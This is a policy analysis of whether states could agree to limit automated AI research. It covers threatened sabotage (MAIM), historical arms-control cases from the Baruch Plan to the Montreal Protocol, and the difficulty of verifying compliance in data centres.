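Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A president could promise this publicly, but American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from it, and other states would no longer be able to punish it themselves. Even a sincere promise gives limited protection, because a later president with much greater power could have different intentions, and power may make a leader more aggressive.

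Patell and Guest also discuss technical ways to prevent an AI system from attacking other states, though the strongest depend on future inventions. They are more hopeful about cases where rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary, because partial reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

A limit on automated research reduces the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. The leader agrees not to acquire overwhelming strength, so it doesn't have to promise to use it kindly. Its rivals can check whether it is keeping the agreement while they are still strong enough to respond. The more a state fears another's future power, the more it should therefore value a limit that binds both. But a secret violation would bring the commitment problem back, since the violator might become too strong to punish.

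### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Sabotage would escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres.

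Hendrycks and Khoja say states should deter fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They think sabotage is feasible because leading AI projects need huge data centres, have weak security and depend on fragile supply chains.

Under MAIM, a state would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded, so MAIM does not depend on retaliation as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject the objection that sabotage would be hard to trace. A company could fear losing its training run even if nobody knew who would attack.

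Critics argue that such a threat needs a clear threshold, which AI progress may not provide. Hendrycks and Khoja cite David Abecassis's warning that fully automated research might lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. They reply that most projections put this at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. They add that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, and no state has tested exactly where that threshold lies.

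That comparison has an important weakness, because everyone would notice if a cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, but a company can automate its research a little more each month without any visible event. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the danger depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and has no discrete threshold. A state might therefore act too late, or attack a project that posed little threat.

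Hidden projects make such mistakes more likely. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argues that rivals may see too little of each other's work and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say this danger comes from the race itself. Their proposal includes transparency and inspections, which would reduce it. This is a fair reply for the full version of MAIM, but in the minimal version, which needs no treaty, each side would have to rely on its spies.

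Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise two further objections. A state might attack too early because of poor intelligence and start a wider conflict. The threat of sabotage might also fail to deter, because a state that stops its project loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged. If success is worth 100 and stopping is worth nothing, a project with a 90% chance of being sabotaged is still worth 10 on average, minus its costs.

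Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would raise those costs, because the state would have to protect its data centres heavily. If rivals reserved the worst sabotage for fully automated research, the state would also have a reason to choose safer methods. The threat would therefore be useful even if it couldn't stop a determined state. They accept the risk of escalation but argue that agreed steps and regular talks about them would reduce it, compared with a race without rules.

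Mueller is more worried about small attacks. A large missile strike would be easy to trace and might bring nuclear retaliation, so a state would probably choose an attack it could deny, such as sabotage, assassination or a cyberattack. Threats of punishment are less effective against such attacks, and a small conflict can grow. The United States has many data centres and several leading companies, so limited sabotage might not stop its research for long.

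Other analysts want states to make AI harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster whoever leads, without slowing AI progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. These approaches conflict with MAIM in one respect, because a threat of sabotage deters a state only if its data centres remain vulnerable.

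### Whether threats could replace an agreement or support one

Threats alone would be a poor substitute for a limit on automated research. Each state would decide for itself what its rival was doing, whether it was too dangerous and how hard to strike. States would also differ in their ability to sabotage rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models.

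Sabotage could be more useful for enforcing an agreement. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a prize of 100, inspectors needed a 95% chance of catching a violator if the only penalty was a race. If sabotage instead set the violator back so far that its rival won, the violator would get 18, and the required chance of detection would fall to (90 − 50)/(90 − 18), or about 56%. This assumes that the sabotage works and does not lead to war.

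Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage could also lead states to negotiate. Governments have little reason to open their data centres to inspection while they feel safe. If they expected their rivals to attack any suspicious project, inspections would let them show that their research was harmless.

The threat of sabotage could also wreck an agreement. Inspectors would need to know where data centres were and what ran in them, and an attacker would want the same information. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections of AI would reveal military and commercial secrets in any case. A state would be even less willing to reveal them to a rival that was preparing sabotage, and might hide or fortify its computers. If a rival then mistakenly destroyed a project that the agreement allowed, the victim would probably leave.

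Threats of sabotage could support a limit only if states agreed in advance on what counts as a violation, what evidence would be required before an attack, and which lesser steps would come first. Reaching that agreement is mostly the same work as negotiating the limit itself, so threats might speed up the negotiations but can't replace them.

### Acting on an expected advantage

A government will act on the power it expects AI to bring, even if that power never arrives. Mueller therefore thinks that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the real rate of progress. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, similarly finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AI will bring decisive advantages.

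Clark (2025) describes the resulting dilemma in *Import AI 430*. Officials who know little about powerful AI can't prepare for it, but those who learn to expect a revolution may become more willing to attack. Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential. But governments have limited control over such beliefs, because AI companies can attract investment by promising dramatic results.

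Some leaders already speak as if the race will have a single winner. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". The speech may not reflect settled policy, but foreign governments have to consider that it might. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in RAND's exercises who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response.

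Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is. She suggests that faster and more open progress could be safer because states would have a clearer shared understanding of each other's capabilities. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself encourages governments and companies to neglect safety. States can be open about their capabilities without moving faster, so an agreement to limit automated research could include openness without the risks of a faster race.

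A leader who believes in a decisive advantage might accept a limit that binds both sides, but only if confident that inspectors would catch a violation in time. A leader who shares Fearon's doubts could accept weaker inspection, because a violation would be less likely to end the country's independence.

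## The historical record: arms limits when being first seemed to matter

Several times since 1945, governments have had to decide whether to limit a technology that had just been developed or soon would be. Three factors are useful for comparing those decisions with one about automated AI research: how much a state expected to gain from being first, how strongly both sides feared the technology itself (apart from what an enemy might do with it), and how easily each side could detect the other's cheating.

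### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to a United Nations commission on 14 June. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also have the sole right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only the best-informed body in the field could tell dangerous work from harmless work. This was an early proposal for international limits on research as well as weapons.

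Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. Baruch also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishing violators, because he expected little time for debate. He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But once the international authority had plants around the world, a country that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

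Five days later, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. His draft convention would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses papers from Stalin's archive to show how the Soviet position developed. In October a scientific adviser warned the leadership that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov then suggested adding permanent international inspection, and Stalin approved this on 9 November. By the end of the year, the Soviet and US governments both said they wanted inspection and disarmament but still disagreed about which should come first.

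Because only the United States had atomic bombs, either order of inspection and disarmament would have been unfair to one side. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and give up its own bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs. If the process then broke down, the Soviet Union would have lost time and secrets, while the United States would have lost little. If disarmament came first, the United States would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American scientists would still know how to make a bomb, though, so the United States could rearm sooner than the Soviet Union could build its first.

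In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. As the Wilson Center essay points out, Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may never have wanted an agreement. He still criticised the American plan and offered a reasoned alternative, which helped him deny the United States political gains from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

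The Baruch Plan is good evidence that a large first-mover advantage can prevent an agreement. It is weaker evidence about smaller limits, because it would have required a closed dictatorship to admit foreign managers and give up its veto on punishment. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that nobody seriously considered a more modest deal that let the Soviet Union build bombs but limited their number and use on both sides. The leaders also mainly feared the bomb in enemy hands, so this case can't show how states would respond to a technology that, unlike an atomic bomb, might escape from its owner.

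### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years, but almost everyone in Washington was still surprised. Some officials and scientists wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. In a memorandum included in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the US Atomic Energy Commission described it as a weapon that would obliterate 100 or more square miles.

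The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee thought this had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

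The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite all nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. The full committee had also concluded that no experiment short of a test could show whether a design worked. A state would therefore have to reveal its violation to find out whether it had a usable weapon.

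McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, explains in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books why the Truman administration did not pursue a mutual ban on hydrogen bomb tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others. In January 1950 Truman met for seven minutes with the three advisers he had chosen, asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Nobody had presented him with the option of a mutual test ban.

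Bundy blames secrecy, hostility between the two camps of advisers and deep distrust of the Soviet Union. Even the head of policy planning at the State Department did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. Several of the officials involved had also worked on the 1946 plan and knew the political danger of seeming soft on inspection. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between building the bomb and giving it up alone, but should have had a third choice. He doesn't claim Stalin would have accepted a test ban.

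The advantage that American leaders feared losing was probably smaller than they thought. York compared the two countries' later tests and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test, it would have had time to catch up and would still have had many more atomic bombs. Bundy finds this convincing technically but not politically, because voters would have punished a president who let the Soviet Union get the hydrogen bomb first.

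The idea came up once more before the first hydrogen bomb test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Vannevar Bush, who had organised much of America's wartime research, suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. The United States could then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviet Union kept its word. Bush offered this as an illustration, not a firm proposal.

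One official, John Ferguson, objected that a deal without inspection would undermine the American argument that inspection was essential to any disarmament. The demand for inspection made sense for hidden bomb factories, but here it became an obstacle to a limit that didn't need inspection. The meeting also discussed a broader "standstill" in armaments. Paul Nitze, by then the State Department's head of policy planning, thought this almost impossible because the two sides would have to agree on definitions and on what counted as parity.

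Nitze later argued that the Soviet Union would use a test ban to catch up and then break it. He also hoped that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten the Soviet Union into disarming. The panel thought a test would instead prove that the weapon was possible and give Soviet scientists a reason to hurry. Its report never reached Truman, and the defence secretary suggested destroying the papers. The United States tested its device on 1 November 1952, and the first Soviet thermonuclear test followed less than a year later.

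Bundy stresses that a test ban could have prevented hydrogen bombs only if it came before the first test. This fits the finding of Abraham and colleagues that restraint is easier while success still seems distant. But the Fermi and Rabi proposal also depended on bomb tests being necessary and visible from abroad, whereas a company that automates its research can test new systems inside its own data centre.

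### Missile defences and multiple warheads

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited one new technology but failed to limit another. The comparison is unusually useful because the same governments were negotiating over both at the same time.

At a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument that defences against long-range missiles would make the arms race worse. By 1972 his government had accepted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Defences were expensive, and the other side could overwhelm them with more missiles, so neither country had to give up a weapon that promised victory. Each also feared that a rival with a working shield might strike first.

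Cheating would also have been slow and visible. A national defence needed huge radars that took years to build, and the treaty prohibited interference with the satellites each side used to watch the other. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar. The treaty survived, but the United States withdrew in 2002 to build new defences.

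Negotiators had much less success with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. The United States began testing them in flight in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973, so a ban on tests in 1970 would have preserved the American lead. The United States proposed banning both tests and deployment, but demanded inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union had always refused. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let it catch up in technology. The United States could not have checked whether Soviet factories were making the weapons.

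The five-year agreement that accompanied the treaty froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, so an American missile with three warheads still counted as one launcher. From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union put MIRVs on larger missiles, some of which could carry up to ten warheads, and American planners began to fear for their missile silos. The American lead had lasted only about five years. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for the United States, said he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

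MIRVs seemed to offer a greater advantage than missile defences, and one side was clearly ahead in developing them. They were also harder to monitor once testing was over, because satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. Both differences made agreement harder, so we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered more. But the MIRV case shows that a state that is ahead may refuse a limit even when it will later regret the race.

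### The secret biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how a broad ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable, unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons and likely to help poorer states if they spread. The United States therefore believed it was giving up little.

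The convention prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It provides no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The difficulty of inspection was already apparent in the 1952 discussion. According to the State Department minutes, Oppenheimer called safeguards against biological weapons "baffling", and Bush said the United States didn't know enough about whether verification was technically possible.

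Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it until defectors began describing the programme in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

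Mistrust was one reason for the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. Some Soviet scientists and officials also expected new methods of genetic engineering to produce better weapons than those the United States had given up. The two governments therefore had different ideas of how much they were giving up when they signed the agreement.

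This case seriously weakens the argument that fear of a technology makes limits easy to keep. Germs can infect the people who make them, and some did so in Sverdlovsk, yet the Soviet government continued making them. Fear of an accident did not outweigh the expected military benefit and the suspicion that the other side was cheating. But Soviet leaders may have thought they could contain the danger, so the case does not show what they would have done if they had expected the weapon to destroy their own country.

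Biological research resembles automated AI research in that much of the work takes place in ordinary-looking laboratories, the same knowledge has peaceful uses, and developers do not need a test that foreign sensors can detect. The main difference is that the Soviet programme never gave Moscow power over the United States. The convention survived almost two decades of secret violation because other weapons still deterred an attack. If automated research produced a compounding lead, other states could not expect the same chance to recover from a secret violation.

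### Two agreements that held better

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Support for a ban grew after a huge American test in March 1954 spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) lists several proposals from 1954. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested a moratorium on large tests in February, India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill" in April, and the American secretary of state asked Eisenhower to explore a halt to hydrogen bomb tests.

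In 1955 the American government decided it would accept a test ban only as part of wider disarmament with inspections. A 1958 study in the State Department archive records its writers' disagreement over whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily. The nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn without a treaty, but the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961, although everyone could see it doing so. Shelton (1992), in *Reflections of a Nuclear Weaponeer*, recalls nine months of work on the 1962 American tests in the Pacific.

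The 1963 treaty was easier to accept because it did not ban underground tests. The two sides had failed to agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. Tests elsewhere were easier to detect. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* (1961), Fisk estimated a 60% to 90% chance of detecting underwater explosions near the Soviet Union and China of 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons, at most 1/35 the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

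Neither superpower gave up much under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and continued to develop new warheads. France and China, which had more to lose because their programmes were younger, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which harmed the testing state's own people as well as everyone else, while leaving most of the military benefit of testing intact.

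The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ones, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Developing countries had ten more years to comply and later received money to help them. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country could gain little by refusing to join and selling CFCs to members.

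For the United States, restraint was worthwhile whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries joined, the benefits would rise to about $3.6 trillion. This matches the case in the two-state worked example where the danger is so great that a state should hold back even if its rival does not.

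There was some cheating under the protocol. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and a year later they traced a large part of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. Measuring stations abroad could detect the violation because the gas spread through the atmosphere, and the delay of several years gave China no power over its rivals.

Scher warns that the perceived upside of AI is much larger than that of CFCs. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when the Montreal Protocol was signed, and compares this with Nvidia's market value of $4 trillion in 2025. The comparison is misleading because it sets the size of a market against the total value of a company's shares, but AI is clearly worth far more to its producers than CFCs were. However, the low cost of replacing CFCs was partly a result of the protocol, because companies had more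 reason to develop substitutes once they knew that governments would restrict CFCs. A limit on automated research would have a similar effect only if it led companies to find safer ways of getting most of the same benefits.

### What a few cases can show

The table compares the seven cases. Its entries are rough judgements of how leaders saw the choice at the time.

| Proposed limit | Gain from being first | Fear of the technology itself | Chance of seeing a violation | Result |
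|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very large | Moderate | Poor before a test | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb tests, 1949–52 | Large | Strong among some advisers | Good | Never offered to the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear tests outside the ground, 1963 | Small | Strong | Good | Held among members |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Small | Moderate | Good | Held for 30 years |
| Multiple warheads, 1970–72 | Large for the leader | Weak | Good for tests, poor afterwards | No limit |
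| Biological weapons, 1972 | Small for one side, larger for the other | Moderate | Poor | Secret violation |
| CFCs, 1987 | Small | Strong | Good | Held, with some cheating |

No limit held where leaders expected a large gain from being first. This supports the prediction that limits on automated research will be hard to agree on, provided governments expect a large gain from it. In the two cases where fear was strong and agreement lasted, the gains were also small and detection was good, so it is impossible to say how much the fear contributed. None of the seven cases combines a large gain with leaders on both sides who believed the technology could destroy its own maker. The hydrogen bomb comes closest. Some advisers thought it endangered humanity as a whole, but Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could build it.

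The seven cases also provide less evidence than seven independent cases would, because six involve the same two superpowers and earlier negotiations affected later ones. For example, the failure in 1946 made American officials less willing to consider a test ban without inspection, and experience with satellites made the 1972 treaty easier to reach.

Selection distorts the results further, because states rarely negotiate limits they expect to refuse. Suppose governments could consider ten undemanding limits and ten demanding ones. They negotiate all the undemanding limits and agree on eight, but negotiate only the two most promising demanding ones and agree on one. Someone who studied only the negotiations would conclude that demanding limits succeed half the time, although governments accepted only one of the ten.

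The historical record can also leave out chances of agreement. The United States never proposed a hydrogen test ban, so nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have refused. The advisers' report stayed largely secret until 1974, and other abandoned ideas may still be in closed archives. States that negotiate don't always want an agreement, either. Stalin took part in negotiations while building his bomb. The record is therefore a poor guide to how often limits succeed, but it is more useful for showing how particular obstacles arise, such as a quarrel over who disarms first.

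### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the present with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he admits that the analogy is imperfect. He thinks China has reason to fear an American cyberattack as long as it lacks a model as good as Mythos, and might respond by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. He wants the United States and China to agree on arms control for AI and to use their joint dominance to stop the most dangerous models from spreading.

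Ferguson argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic forces until it had caught up, but that China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. This is the weakest part of his analogy, because the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946 and responded with a crash programme. Its behaviour fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the state that is behind may race while the leading state would prefer to pause, though the MIRV talks suggest that the leading state doesn't always want to pause.

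A country that is behind may still agree to limits. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States when it signed the test ban in 1963, though the treaty did not prevent it from catching up. China might similarly accept a limit that reduced its vulnerability without keeping it in second place. The United States also has a shorter lead in AI than it had in atomic weapons, where its monopoly lasted four years. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. A short lead gives the leader less to protect, unless automated research makes that lead grow.

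Scher is more cautious, citing the nuclear treaties as evidence that states have done something similar before, not that an AI treaty would be easy. He points out that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that most people already regard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous. Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of agreement about AI's dangers. The Montreal Protocol also restricted private companies, but negotiators in 1963 and 1987 could point to measurements of fallout and ozone loss that rival governments accepted.

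AI is also harder to divide into peaceful and military parts. Baruch proposed to let countries use small research reactors while an international authority ran the dangerous plants, though he expected to revise the dividing line as the science changed. Scher notes that making AI more powerful directly makes it more dangerous. A model that is better at research could speed up medicine, weapons design and the development of its successor. Governments would therefore find it harder to copy the 1963 bargain, in which they gave up the most harmful way of testing weapons but kept almost all of the military benefit.

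## Technical studies: whether a violation could be detected in time

The lasting arms limits covered things a rival could detect from a distance, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere and giant radars. Automated AI research happens inside data centres, looks much like ordinary computing and requires nothing as visible as a nuclear test. Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. It expects an enormous incentive to break a pause secretly, because whoever continued while others stopped could take the lead.

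### Why research is harder to check than training

A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Investigators could look for such sites by studying power grids, interviewing staff and listening to whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records, security cameras and checks that a building matches its declared design, which nuclear inspectors already carry out.

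These methods can establish where the chips are and whether anyone has moved them, but to check compliance with a limit on automated research, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing. A company's AI agents might write software for a bank in the morning and improve the company's next model in the afternoon. In both cases, the chips run a finished model that produces text and code. Under the Beijing wording, inspectors would also have to know whether people had approved the work and assisted with it, which they could not learn from a power meter.

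### Breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. For automated research, it means the time other states have to detect a violation, agree on a response and carry it out before the effect becomes irreversible.

Suppose a state secretly starts fully automated research while its rivals keep to the limit. Its AI either doubles in capability every six months or follows the accelerating path described earlier, where the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. The rivals need three months to decide on a response and three more to stop the project. The table shows how many months they have to detect the violation, depending on how large an advantage must be to become irreversible.

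| Irreversible advantage | Breakout time, steady progress | Time left for detection | Breakout time, accelerating progress | Time left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 18 | 12 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| 16 times | 24 | 18 | 15.2 | 9.2 |
| 64 times | 36 | 30 | 17.6 | 11.6 |

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the project each month, and an eightfold advantage is irreversible. They then have a 93% chance of finding it in time on the steady path and about an 80% chance on the accelerating one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both chances are high enough to deter a violator that faced heavy trade sanctions, but not one that faced only a race.

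Nobody knows the breakout time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that it could be short while AI chips exist, because a state could quickly use them for forbidden work. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But people would then no longer be able to use existing AI, so Scher and colleagues would rather keep the chips and monitor them.

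Breakout time can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if an agreement limits models but not research, companies will accumulate discoveries they aren't allowed to use, and a company that then broke the agreement could improve its models very quickly. In the example, a state with enough unused discoveries for two doublings would reach an eightfold advantage in less than three months on the accelerating path. Its rivals need six months to respond, so even immediate detection would come too late. Rivals with the same unused discoveries could also catch up quickly, so the danger is greatest when one side has more of them than the other.

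### Why inspections can reveal too much

States rarely agree to avoid arms races, even though these cost both sides a lot of money. A state could remove the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would also learn about other weapons, weak points and targets. A deal has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking or rearming. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

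In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms and another can monitor it. If we ignore a small discount for the future, the first state keeps the deal when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not succeeded, S is the most the deal can offer the state above what it would get without one, G is the gain from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

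For example, let S be 20, G be 100, k be 1 and λ be 10%. Monitoring then has to expose at least 39% of unsuccessful efforts. The requirement rises to 94% if either G doubles to 200 or λ doubles to 20% while the other values stay the same. A compounding lead could increase both the gain from cheating and the chance of quick success, so a limit on automated research would need very good monitoring. If a state thought that any inspection system able to expose more than 70% of efforts would leave it open to attack, it could accept a deal in the first case but not in the other two.

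A deal can be possible even when the temptation to cheat is large. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave the inspecting state no information of military use, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, even if a violator could quickly gain a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other state would notice an attempt to cheat at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. It would therefore lose nothing by signing, and both states would save the cost of an arms race.

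This result is a good reply to the claim that first-mover advantage alone makes an agreement impossible. But in the model, weapons only change how two states divide a fixed set of benefits. Automated research could also produce new medicines and wealth, which the states would have to give up under an agreement. If both expect more from a race than from a deal, as they do in the two-state example when the risk of catastrophe is low, even perfect inspection won't lead them to agree.

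Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in negotiations with Iraq, among the great powers after the First World War, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections could never reassure the rest of the world, and this contributed to the war in 2003. The most successful limits between the world wars covered large warships, which states could count through spying. These cases show that the trade-off can prevent agreements, but three settings are too few to establish how often it does.

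The trade-off may be especially severe for automated research, because what inspectors would need to see is itself valuable. An inspector who studies a company's training methods could help a rival copy them, whereas one who visits a missile base learns about the missiles but can't take any away. The leading state would then lose part of its lead by proving that it wasn't extending it. Independent evaluators inside companies could reduce this problem if they reported only whether a company was complying.

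### Permitted and forbidden work that look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify two properties of a technology that worsen the trade-off. The first is how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets they will see.

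Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. States almost never agreed on limits when a technology's military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and many industries used it, as with drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because few industries use it, so states could accept intrusive inspections even though peaceful and military programmes look similar. Warships also fall outside it because a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, even though many industries build and use ships.

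Automated AI research seems to belong in the dead zone. Inspectors would have to tell permitted research from forbidden research, which is as hard as telling civilian use from military use. A data centre can switch from one kind of research to the other almost at once, and companies, hospitals and armies may all depend on the same computers. This makes agreement difficult but not impossible, since Vaynman and Volpe stress that technology is only one influence on whether states agree. A treaty could also have states move their most advanced AI research into a few declared data centres, away from military and commercial work, so that inspectors could look closely without learning much else.

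In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can also lead rivals to try an agreement, because they are less sure how the other will behave. Some choose light monitoring as a hedge, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at MIRI offer the most detailed plan for checking compliance with a limit. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's executive council, and each could carry out its own checks on the other.

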